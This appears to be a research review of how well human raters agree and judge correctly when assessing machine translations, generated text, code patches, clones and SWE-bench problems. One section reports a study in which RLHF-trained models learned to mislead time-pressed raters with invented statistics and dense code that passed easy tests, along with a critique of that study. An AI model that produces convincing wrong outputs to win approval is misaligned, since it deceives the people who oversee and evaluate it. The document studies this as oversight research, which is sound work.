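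After the practice texts, half of the reasons people gave for their judgements concerned content, about twice the earlier share. "Definitely" answers rose from about 50% to about 65%, a larger increase than in accuracy. Agreement stayed very low and did not indicate who was right. The trained group with the highest alpha, 0.11, had read the written advice and judged stories, and its members were right 50% of the time.

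These results measure how well people identify a text's origin, not how well they judge its quality. A cook who can't guess who wrote a recipe could still notice that it leaves out the eggs. The texts may also have contained clues despite the chance-level score, since later studies have found people who detect AI-written text well.

The models are also old. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi text, reports a kappa of 0.54 among raters judging whether a person or a language model was the author, far higher than anything Clark and colleagues found. Raters agreed more on fluency (0.719) and on factual accuracy (an alpha of 0.776), although checking facts usually takes more knowledge than judging fluency. The small gap between the last two figures means little because they are different coefficients, but a simple link between complexity and disagreement would predict the least agreement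 on factual accuracy, and the study clearly didn't find that.

### Scoring a sentence or a whole document

The study that comes closest to varying complexity directly is about machine translation. Castilho (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, which appeared in the HumEval workshop proceedings, hired eight professional translators to judge translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The material was 14 short documents with 513 sentences in total. The translators worked in three ways:

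- They scored single sentences in random order, without context.
- They scored each sentence with the full document in view.
- They gave one score to the whole document, straight after scoring its sentences.

Raters scored adequacy (how much of the meaning came through) and fluency from 1 to 4, and picked the better of two translations. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each of the two document sets.

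| Judgement | Random sentence | Sentence in context | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, set 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Adequacy, set 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Fluency, set 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Fluency, set 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Better translation, set 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Better translation, set 2 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The comparison between sentences in context and whole documents is better controlled, because the same translators judged the same texts both ways. Alpha was lower for the whole document in all six rows. The translators had the full document in view each time, so the amount of text in front of them can't explain the difference. But to rate the whole document, they had to combine many judgements into one. One translator said that weighing the number of mistakes against their seriousness "took some calculations". Another didn't know how much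 a few mistranslated key words should count against some excellent sentences. Three of the eight gave their overall adequacy and fluency scores without rereading anything.

These figures are shaky, however, because the 14 documents were split between two sets, leaving only a handful of texts behind each whole-document figure. When Castilho calculated agreement over both sets together, the difference for adequacy vanished, with alphas of 0.16 for random sentences, 0.18 for sentences in context and 0.19 for whole documents. Agreement was still lower for whole documents on fluency and on choosing the better translation.

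The translators found it easier and less tiring to spot errors with the document in view than in isolated sentences. In an earlier phase of the work, described in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021), they judged full texts as single units, without scoring the sentences separately, and found this much more tiring than judging single sentences. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz et al., 2021) found that showing raters the entire document on one screen raised their agreement on document scores, though it took them considerably longer. Together, these results suggest that context helps raters and that the difficulty comes from having to reduce a document to a single score.

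Context also exposed errors in translations that raters of isolated sentences had agreed were good. In a speech by Michelle Obama, the machine had translated "Thank you so much" as "Muito obrigado", which is what a man would say. Castilho reports that the translators who saw only that sentence all gave it full marks, although one commented that the right form depended on the context. Translators who saw the speech could catch the mistake, but one still overlooked the context.

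Something similar happened with "We love you", which Obama says to a hall full of schoolgirls but the machine translated as if she were speaking to one person. All the raters accepted the translation when they saw the sentence without context, but their adequacy scores diverged once they had context. The simpler task produced more agreement because it hid the error. Castilho therefore advises against rating random single sentences.

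### Marking individual errors

Marking errors spares raters from combining everything into one score, but they have to search the text and decide what counts as an error. In 2025, studies of professional translators and crowd workers found low agreement on this task too.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, studied professional translators who regularly mark errors in machine translations. The texts were news articles, translated from Chinese into English or from English into German. Agreement was measured by a character-level F1 score, which is 1 if two raters mark exactly the same characters with the same severity and 0 if their marks never overlap. Pairs of raters scored between 0.31 and 0.35. (F1 isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with alpha.)

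Riley and colleagues then gave finished sets of marks back to the raters to edit, without saying who had made them. Raters changed or deleted 17% to 19% of their own marks, about half the rate for other raters' marks (33% to 38%). This suggests that much of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

The raters also found many errors they had missed. For every 100 of their own marks that they reviewed, they added another 30 to 41. Agreement between raters rose after the review, mostly because of these additions. When two translators mark different errors, it is often because each has overlooked some of what the other found, and they may not disagree about those errors.

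Raters who review existing error marks may trust marks that are wrong. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to some translations, and reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in the Chinese-English texts and 25% in the English-German ones. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79% of the false marks.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, checked whether crowd workers' error marks were correct. The workers marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from tables of data. Only 50 of 230 candidates had passed the qualification test. Even so, the researchers judged only 49 of the 108 marks they examined correct, or about 45%. Another 4 were partly correct, 17 had the wrong error type, 31 were incorrect and 7 were impossible to decide. If the 17 mislabelled marks also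 pointed to real problems, then about 65% of the marks did.

The 45% is an estimate by fallible judges, and only one researcher checked each mark. When the researchers had all marked the same 12 texts earlier, their average F1 with one another was 0.444. To qualify, crowd workers had to score above 0.5 against the researchers' marks on five of those texts. A different researcher might well have reached another verdict on some of the 108 marks. The check also covered only the marks that workers made, not the errors they missed.

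Longer source material had a surprising effect in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025). Crowd workers compared very short hotel summaries, called highlights, with the hotel descriptions they summarized, and marked anything in a highlight that was unsupported, misleading or wrong. One campaign used shorter descriptions and another used longer ones, but the highlights were brief in both, so the campaigns differed in how much text a worker had to search to check a claim.

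Agreement was higher with the longer descriptions. When the error types had to match, F1 was 0.199 with the longer descriptions and 0.106 with the shorter ones. When only the location counted, it was 0.340 and 0.284. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better ratings, however. Experts inside the company checked 60 marks from the two campaigns and found no actual error in 32 of them. False marks were more common with the longer descriptions, which were harder to search. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error.

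This could explain the higher agreement too. If a highlight mentions a pool and two workers both miss it in a long description, they will mark the same words and agree on a mistake. But the hotels also differed between the campaigns, and the workers were not very careful. Only 24% passed both attention checks, one of which contained praise for a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River.

The workers also erred in an unexpected direction. They too often reported errors that weren't there, whereas the first of the four explanations predicts that raters who judge by appearances will accept too many wrong outputs. The workers had been told to look for errors, and that may have influenced them more than how convincing the highlights were.

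Raters also disagree when choosing an error type. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two people marked expressions of opinion in book reviews. Their average F-score was 0.698 for locating the expressions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 for labelling them with particular kinds of attitude. People wrote those reviews, so the experiment is only a parallel to rating generated text, but the hotel study had a similar gap between agreement on location and agreement on type.

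Annotators can disagree about where the errors are and still agree on which systems make more of them. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) measures agreement among its three annotators at several levels, from single words up to the total number of errors per system. Agreement on the totals is enough to rank systems, provided the annotators don't all miss the same errors, but not to tell a developer which sentence to fix.

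### Complex tasks with high agreement

Some recent studies report high agreement on tasks that look complex. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), raters scored several kinds of text in several languages. Agreement was around 0.88 or higher for headlines and translations, and lowest overall for paraphrases, at 0.70 to 0.77. Raters have little to read when they compare a sentence with its paraphrase, but they must decide how much the wording can change before the meaning does. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to this subjectivity. For summaries, agreement on clarity was 0.68, lower than on the other qualities scored.

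These figures look better than the alphas above partly because the index compares the spread of the ratings with the largest spread possible on the scale. If nearly every output is good and every rater gives it a 4 or a 5, the index is high even when the raters disagree about which outputs deserve a 5.

*From Judgments to Issues*, a legal study from 2026, shows the same difficulty more sharply. Two annotators scored a language model's account of the legal issues in 20 court judgments, a task that requires long reading and specialist knowledge. They gave identical scores between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the quality being rated, and were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time. But most items received the same rating, close to the top of the scale, and the paper warns that kappa is unstable under such conditions. With so few poor answers in the sample, we can tell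 little from their scores about whether the annotators would have agreed on which answers were bad.

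## Agreement among raters of code, patches and code summaries

Unlike most prose, code can be checked by running it, and a single wrong output proves that a rater who called the program correct was mistaken. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates plausible patches (changes to a program, usually meant to fix a bug) from correct ones. A patch is plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if the patched program behaves as intended in every case.

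Code is also hard to read in isolation. A reader learns little from a line such as `save(record, true)` without finding the definition of `save`, which may be in another project. A rater who sees only part of the code has to guess from the names what the line does.

Software engineering researchers ask raters whether a patch fixes a bug, whether a one-sentence summary describes a function well, whether two pieces of code are copies of each other, and whether a programming problem is a fair test.

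### Judging machine-made bug fixes

Automatic repair tools often produce patches that pass the available tests without fixing the bug, so people have to check them. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) had 35 professional developers check 189 patches that eight tools had made for 13 real projects, with five developers judging each patch. The developers had an average of 3.5 years of work experience, and none had written the original code.

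The developers saw each machine-made patch beside the fix that the project's own programmers had written, along with the source files and the output of the failing tests. They judged whether the two patches were equivalent, answering "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Because they had the programmers' fix, they didn't have to work out what the program should do, which can be the hardest part. The comparison still took some thought, because correct patches don't all look alike. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, found that 45 of 177 correct machine-made patches differed in their code from the programmers' own fix.

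All five developers gave the same answer for 118 of the 189 patches (62.4%), and a majority agreed on 187 (98.9%). Krippendorff's alpha, excluding "I don't know" answers, was 0.734, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. The gap between the two percentages is consistent with high individual agreement. If each developer independently gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, all five would do so for only about 62% of the patches.

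The developers contradicted each other more often about patches that the majority accepted than about those it rejected. Of the 152 patches the majority rejected, all five developers thought 95 were wrong, and for another 37 the only developers who didn't say so answered that they didn't know. Each of the other 20 (13%) was judged correct by at least one developer. The majority accepted 35 patches, and 12 of these (34%) were judged wrong by at least one developer. Thirty-five is a small number, but the pattern makes sense because a rater can reject a patch after finding one difference that matters, but has to rule out all such differences to accept it.

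Le and colleagues also found that developers spent slightly longer on patches they disagreed about. Based on the reported effect size, a disputed case took longer than an undisputed one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For cases that ended in "I don't know", the figure was about 73%.

These times are weak evidence about complexity. Le and colleagues first treat disagreement as a sign that a patch was difficult, and check that conscientious raters spent longer on such patches. Later they treat time as the sign of difficulty, and conclude that the developers and the makers of the repair tools differed over the harder patches. Disagreement and time are both reasonable signs of difficulty, but neither identifies what made a patch hard, and nobody had graded the patches for complexity beforehand.

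The tool makers had labelled the same patches earlier, and 88.8% of their labels matched the developers' majority. In ten of the 21 mismatches, the tool makers had accepted a patch that the developers rejected. The reverse happened twice, and in the other nine cases the tool makers were undecided. This pattern would be consistent with people being lenient towards their own tools, although some of the patches came from competitors' tools.

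Two programs that generate tests provided a partial check on accuracy. They found inputs on which 51 of the patches behaved differently from the correct fix, and the majority had rejected all 51. Individual developers were less reliable. For ten of the 27 patches that one program exposed, at least one developer had answered "Yes" or "I don't know". The programs missed most of the patches that the majority rejected, so they can't confirm that the accepted ones were correct.

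To find out why developers dissented, Le and colleagues asked 11 who had differed from the majority to look at the patch again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. Much of the dissent looks like error, and some of it like disagreement about how strictly to read "equivalent". But Le and colleagues wrote only to dissenters, so it is unclear how many in the majority would also have changed their minds.

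Wu and colleagues are cautious about using these labels as a gold standard. They note that at least one developer dissented on 71 patches, though on 37 of those the dissenters only said they didn't know. They also stress that the developers didn't maintain the projects, so their consensus is an outside opinion and not direct evidence of the projects' unwritten requirements. In another study they discuss, generated tests flagged as incorrect 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and that the tests had raised false alarms on the other six patches.

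For the 2019 study, Wang and colleagues had 27 third-year undergraduates check 174 patches in much the same way, with three students per patch. All three agreed on 87.9% of the patches. The students were unanimous more often than the professionals, partly because three people are more likely to all agree than five. If each rater gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, groups of three would be unanimous about 75% of the time.

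Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of patches. The tool makers had already labelled all 174 patches as correct, and the students accepted nearly all of them, so the students' answers would often have matched by chance. The published counts imply a multi-rater kappa of only 0.29 to 0.37 for the students, depending on whether the dissenters said "No" or "I don't know", compared with an average kappa of 0.691 for the professionals.

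### Ten kinds of judgement compared

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, collected human ratings from five earlier datasets to see whether language models could do some of the rating. They calculated agreement the same way for ten tasks, and the table shows the average alpha between pairs of human raters.

| Question for the raters | Ratings per item | Mean alpha |
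|---|---|---|
| Is this summary of a function accurate? | 3 | 0.38 |
| Does the summary contain all the important information? | 3 | 0.40 |
| Does it contain only necessary information? | 3 | 0.24 |
| Are these two summaries similar? | 3 | 0.64 |
| Does this variable's name suit its value? | 11 | 0.52 |
| Does this sentence from a requirements document state a cause and effect? | At least 2 | 0.44 |
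| Do these two functions have the same goal? | 3 | 0.83 |
| Do they perform the same operations? | 3 | 0.74 |
| Do they have the same effects? | 3 | 0.71 |
| Did this code change resolve a static-analysis warning? | 2 | 0.80 |

The four questions about summaries are the fairest to compare, because the same six programmers answered them about the same 420 summaries. Agreement was highest on whether two summaries were similar, which a rater can judge by comparing two sentences. It was lower on whether a summary was accurate or complete, which the rater can judge only by also understanding the function. These three results are consistent with the idea that complexity lowers agreement.

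Conciseness fits this pattern less well, because alpha was only 0.24 even though deciding whether a summary contains anything unnecessary takes no more reading than deciding whether it is accurate. One of the six programmers was strict about conciseness and agreed little with the others. People can reasonably differ about how much detail is necessary, and conciseness is one of the criteria for which He, Shan and colleagues doubt that a single true rating exists.

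In one example, a function prints a message when it receives news about the status of a file. A machine-written summary describes it as "called when file status information has been received". Of the three raters, one agreed that this was accurate, one disagreed and one strongly disagreed. The summary explains when the function runs but not what it does, so whether it counts as accurate depends on what the rater expects of a summary.

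Ahmed and colleagues offer the other example as an easy case. The function searches a registry, which is a list of plugins, for a plugin with a given name. According to the summary, it "checks if the plugin contains the given plugin name". All three raters strongly agreed that this was accurate. Read literally, the summary is wrong, because the function looks for the name in the registry, not inside a plugin. The raters may have understood the intended meaning and forgiven the wording, or they may have missed the mistake.

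Agreement on static-analysis warnings was the second highest in the table, with an alpha of 0.80. Static-analysis tools look for possible faults in code without running it, and two raters had to decide whether later changes to the code had dealt with a warning. Christoph Treude, one of the researchers, told Jones, in *Reducing human effort in rating software*, that this requires a rater to examine the code changes, the project's history and the meaning of the warning. The result is harder to reconcile with a simple rule that agreement falls steadily as raters have to read and know more, since that rule would put this task near the bottom of the table.

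The definitions of the answers may explain this. A warning was "closed" if it had disappeared because somebody changed or removed the code, "open" if it was still there, and "unknown" if the file was gone or had changed too much to tell. Raters had to find out a lot, but once they knew the facts, the definitions left little to their judgement. A summary takes much less reading, but raters have to decide for themselves how serious each flaw is. This explanation is a guess, and the figure of 0.80 comes from a single pair of raters.

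Raters also agreed closely on whether two functions do the same thing, although comparing functions takes more reading than comparing sentences. Agreement was higher on the functions' goals (0.83) than on their effects (0.71), which may require closer tracing of the code. Comparisons between the five datasets are less reliable because the raters, the items and the number of possible answers all differed.

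### When the context is missing

The people who rated static-analysis warnings could look up what they needed, but Wang and colleagues lacked important context in their 2025 comparison of LLM judges with human raters. They wanted to score functions that language models had written to fit into real projects. Such functions rely on other code, called dependencies, and the dataset gave only their names. The models couldn't use the dependencies properly and wrote code so hard to interpret that meaningful human scores were almost impossible.

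Wang and colleagues repaired the task by choosing functions with no more than five dependencies. They then used GPT-4o to add a short description of each dependency and how to call it, and checked the additions by hand. Two raters scored the new functions from 1 to 5 with a reference answer in view. Their scores correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.86 for programs translated between programming languages and 0.74 for code summaries.

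There is no figure for the raters' agreement before the repair, so the repair's effect on agreement can't be measured. The repair helped the models as well as the raters, and better code is probably easier to score. But the case does show that even skilled raters can fail to judge well because of what the researchers left out.

Wang and colleagues also found that many of the dataset's reference code summaries, which came from the functions' own documentation, were wrong. They had to select new items and check each one by hand before the raters could start.

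### What counts as a copy

Code clones are similar or identical passages in a program, often made by copying and pasting. They make a program harder to maintain because someone who fixes a bug in one copy may forget the other. Researchers who build clone-finding tools have often tested them against a benchmark that depends on the judgement of one researcher, Bellon, who spent 77 hours looking at 6,528 candidate clones and accepted 4,319.

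Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Assessment of Bellon's Clone Benchmark*, showed 18 students 1,080 of the clones that Bellon had accepted. Two students judged each clone using Bellon's definition, without knowing this. Charpentier and colleagues estimate from these judgements that two new raters would both accept 48% to 54% of the benchmark's clones, only one would accept 34% to 40%, and neither would accept the remaining 10% to 14%.

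The students hardly agreed with each other either. Taking the middle of each range, two students gave the same answer 63% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance, which implies a kappa of around 0.13. Bellon had already removed the candidates he thought were clearly not clones, which made a high kappa harder to reach, but the students still rejected many clones that their partners accepted.

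Better-qualified raters also struggled to agree. *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment* (Kapser, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) reports judgements of candidate code clones by experts at an international workshop. Fewer than half of the candidates got the same verdict from at least 80% of the experts. The experts mostly understood the code in the same way but applied different criteria. This fits the view that the task itself causes the disagreement, since the field had no objective definition of a clone.

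Raters still disagreed about code clones when asked to judge them for a specific purpose. In *Raters' Reliability in Clone Benchmarks Construction*, Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues (2017) took about 600 clones from two projects and asked raters whether each one mattered for particular kinds of maintenance, such as tidying up the code or changing both copies together. For each project, one rater was a main developer and three were outsiders. The outsiders seldom agreed with each other or with the developer, and they sometimes gave a different answer when they saw a clone again. They had the most difficulty with clones that the developer considered real.

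Different criteria can't fully explain why a rater would contradict an earlier answer. Outsiders may also lack knowledge that isn't in the code, such as which parts of the project the developers expect to change. However, the study used only two developers as the standard, and all the raters were among its authors.

Raters in the datasets that Ahmed and colleagues used also compared two pieces of code, and their alpha was 0.83 when they judged whether two functions had the same goal. They saw complete functions and answered a more specific question. The raters and the code also differed, but agreement this high makes it unlikely that comparing two pieces of code is in itself too complex for people to agree on.

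### Faults that trained developers missed

SWE-bench is a set of programming problems for testing AI systems. Each problem gives the system the code of a real Python project and a description of a bug or missing feature in it. Hidden tests, taken from the project's own solution, determine whether the system has succeeded. This is unfair if the tests require something the description doesn't mention.

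OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair problems. OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers examine 1,699 problems. The developers had to pass an entry test and received detailed feedback during training. They weren't necessarily experts on the projects but had time to get to know the code. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 for missing information in the description and for tests that would fail a valid solution.

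OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three raters gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. It expected the rule to discard some good problems but wanted to be confident in those that remained.

That confidence was misplaced. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second examination of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviews found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

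For each of those 82 problems, three trained developers had agreed that there was no serious fault. If the later reviewers are right, that unanimous verdict was wrong for at least 16% of the 500 problems.

One of the faulty problems came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another problem, the tests cover three issues that the project's programmers had fixed together, but the description covers only one. Both faults are easy to understand once pointed out, but to find them a rater has to compare the description with the tests and imagine valid solutions other than the project's own.

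The second group of reviewers had two advantages. It had at least twice as many people per problem, and it examined problems that a capable model kept failing, which is a reason to suspect the tests. Wu and colleagues note that a sample chosen this way can show how problems go wrong but not how common the faults are in the whole benchmark.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding similar faults in it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 problems as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each of these and judged 249 to be broken. In a parallel review, a researcher made the final decisions with the help of AI agents and judged 200 to be broken. The two reviews' fault categories matched in 74% of cases.

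Judging a solution to one of these problems can be harder still. Wu and colleagues discuss an audit of 877 solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Further tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the project's own solution. The auditors examined 77 suspicious ones by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. In the study by Le and colleagues, "I don't know" made up less than 6% of the answers. Those developers only had to say whether a small patch was equivalent to the correct fix, whereas the auditors already knew that the solutions differed and had to decide whether the difference was allowed.

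## How often raters are right when the answer is known

Researchers have three main ways to get correct answers without relying on the raters being tested. They can run a program against a large set of tests, plant bugs in code and count how many the reviewers find, or ask people who have much more time than the raters. Like tests, the other two methods are imperfect. Planted bugs don't show what else a reviewer overlooked. People with more time are still making human judgements, so comparing raters with them shows only how much worse raters do when hurried.

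### Judging answers and programs against the clock

Wen and colleagues used the first and third methods. For a reading task, they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each rater saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five readers who had no time limit.

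Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program on them. The correct verdict came from tests supplied with each problem, 34 on average.

These raters were better than average. Wen and colleagues began with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, gave each of them ten practice items, and removed those who cheated, were careless or kept agreeing with the model. They also paid raters more for correct verdicts.

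The raters judged outputs from two versions of each model on 250 questions. The first version had learned by imitating existing answers or programs. The second was trained further with RLHF, using an automatic reward in place of human approval. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two such rewards, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on their general preferences between chatbot replies. On the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The table shows how the raters did on each version.

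| Task and reward | Rater error, before | Rater error, after | False positive rate, before | False positive rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but the share of their outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, which makes the comparison fair.

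Even before the extra training (the "before" columns), raters misjudged more than 40% of the answers on the reading task, when they would have misjudged about half by guessing. They did better on the programs but still accepted about three in ten of the wrong ones.

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than tossing a coin. Accepting wrong answers can explain only part of it. If about half of the model's answers were right, the raters must also have failed to accept about half of those. Part of the error may come from the scoring, because raters could say they weren't sure and Wen and colleagues counted that as a rejection.

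The raters put in at least as much effort after the training as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programs they spent slightly longer on the second version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up.

The outputs had also become more convincing. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the first version's was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The second version's arguments were consistent and included persuasive, invented statistics. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on the forum Stack Overflow, as evidence that raters also approve long, flawed answers.

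The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the rater's tests made the worse program look better. The second version's program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the first version's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

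### Errors that raters share

The programming task also shows that agreement can overstate accuracy. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but at only 0.49 with the truth. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would be correlated only through the truth, at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation was more than twice that, so something other than correctness was leading them to the same answers.

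The raters' choice of tests is a likely cause. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, and less strongly with its results on the full set. Two people who both try a couple of easy inputs will tend to approve the same faulty programs. Raters also read code in similar ways, often looking first for places where a program might run past the end of a list. Such mistakes were common in the first version's programs but rare in the second's.

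Hiring more raters with the same habits would do little to reduce errors like these, because they remain when ratings are pooled. They can also favour whichever system makes the more convincing mistakes.

### Why the error rates rose

Wen and colleagues presented their results as an unintended effect of ordinary training. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code. They found that the training program had cut every passage off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable. The model that gave out the rewards saw no passage at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

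Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the reward based on general preferences, this time using the full passages and a newer model that reasoned step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had not improved. Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran a version with the new model and the passages cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text explains much of the difference.

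The challenge is weaker for the programs. Training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense code. But in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included there, Wen and colleagues say that cutting texts short is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

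Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading, but it doesn't affect the measurements of the raters. The raters could read the full passages and still accepted wrong answers at the rates in the table. Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models that were rewarded only for being correct, and the false positive rate rose much less for those versions. Raters' accuracy seems to depend heavily on what the outputs were optimised for.

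These results don't directly show that complexity lowers accuracy, because the questions were the same before and after the training, and only the answers changed. The arguments became more persuasive. The programs became harder to read but also better at passing simple tests, so the two effects can't be separated. Comparing the reading task with the programming task doesn't help either, because the raters, time limits and available tools all differed.

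The time limits were also severe, particularly for the reading task, and the models were small and far weaker than today's. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the false positive rate today could be higher or lower.

### Large and small code changes

Research on code review comes closer to testing the effect of complexity. In a code review, a developer reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the project. Researchers can vary the change and count how many planted bugs reviewers find.

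In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) compared reviews of small and large changes. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three changes to an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. The small change displayed 31 lines of code and contained three bugs. Of the two large changes, one displayed 233 lines and contained ten bugs, and the other displayed 490 lines and contained nine. Reviewers had no time limit, and the instructions encouraged them to report anything they suspected.

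The reviewers found 59% of the bugs in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Because the bugs differed between the changes, Baum and colleagues also compared one type that appeared in both, a function call that passed two values in the wrong order. A reviewer can notice this only by comparing the call with the function's definition. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found it. One of the large changes contained two such bugs. Of the 25 developers who reviewed that change before the other large one, nine (36%) found the first bug and eight (32%) found the second.

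The difference is even clearer within individual reviewers, so differences in skill between them can't explain it. Twenty reviewers found the bug in the small change but missed the first of the two bugs in the large change, and only one did the reverse. For the second bug, the counts were 23 and one.

Tiredness might explain the difference between the small and large changes, because developers always reviewed the small one first. However, the 25 developers who reviewed this large change last found its two swapped calls about as often as those who reviewed it earlier: ten found the first and eight found the second. If tiredness were the main cause, they should have done worse.

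A better explanation may be that reviewers gave each line of the larger changes less attention. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change, or about 16 seconds per displayed line, compared with about 7 seconds per line on the 233-line change and 3 seconds per line on the 490-line one. Baum and colleagues can't say whether the larger changes overloaded the reviewers or the reviewers chose to put in less effort. Better pay or more time might fix a lack of effort, but not necessarily overload.

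Reviewers found 35% of the bugs in each of the two large changes, although one was twice as long as the other, so the number of lines can't be the only thing that affects the share of bugs they find. The shorter change had the more complex algorithm, which may have offset the difference in length, but two changes are too few to tell.

Developers in general may do worse than this, because only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the first review finished all three, and those who dropped out had done less well on the small change. However, the reviewers were new to the code and lacked their usual tools, which probably made the task harder than everyday review.

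### Bugs that span several places

A swapped call is what Baum and colleagues call a delocalised defect, a bug that is much easier to find by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Such bugs seem the clearest case of coordinative complexity. If combining information is what makes them hard to find, reviewers who can hold more in mind should find more of them.

Baum and colleagues tested this by measuring the working memory of 45 of the developers, who had to remember letters while solving small sums. Working memory holds information during a mental task. Scores correlated at 0.24 (Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings) with the number of delocalised bugs found and at almost exactly zero with the number of other bugs found. The pattern fits the prediction, although the correlation is weak. Time spent on the review correlated more strongly with finding delocalised bugs, at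 0.44.

If large changes lower accuracy by overloading working memory, reviewers with less working memory should lose the most accuracy when they move from a small change to a large one. Baum and colleagues also tested this prediction and found no difference close to statistical significance.

The other two bugs in the small change were wrong limits in a check, which a reviewer could find by reading a single function. The published average implies that reviewers found these only half the time, compared with 76% for the swapped call, which required combining two pieces of code. So needing to combine code didn't make a bug harder to find than a subtle error in one place, at least when there was little other code around. It may matter more when the pieces are far apart, but the experiment can't show this because the large changes differed from the small one in so many other ways.

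### The same bug in a later file

Reviewers can also miss a bug because of where it appears. Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two bugs in a change that spanned several files. One was a discount rule that wrongly left out customers at membership level 2, and the other was a missing instruction that gave orders sent to the UK the wrong shipping cost. About half of the 106 participants saw the discount bug in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, and the rest saw the positions swapped.

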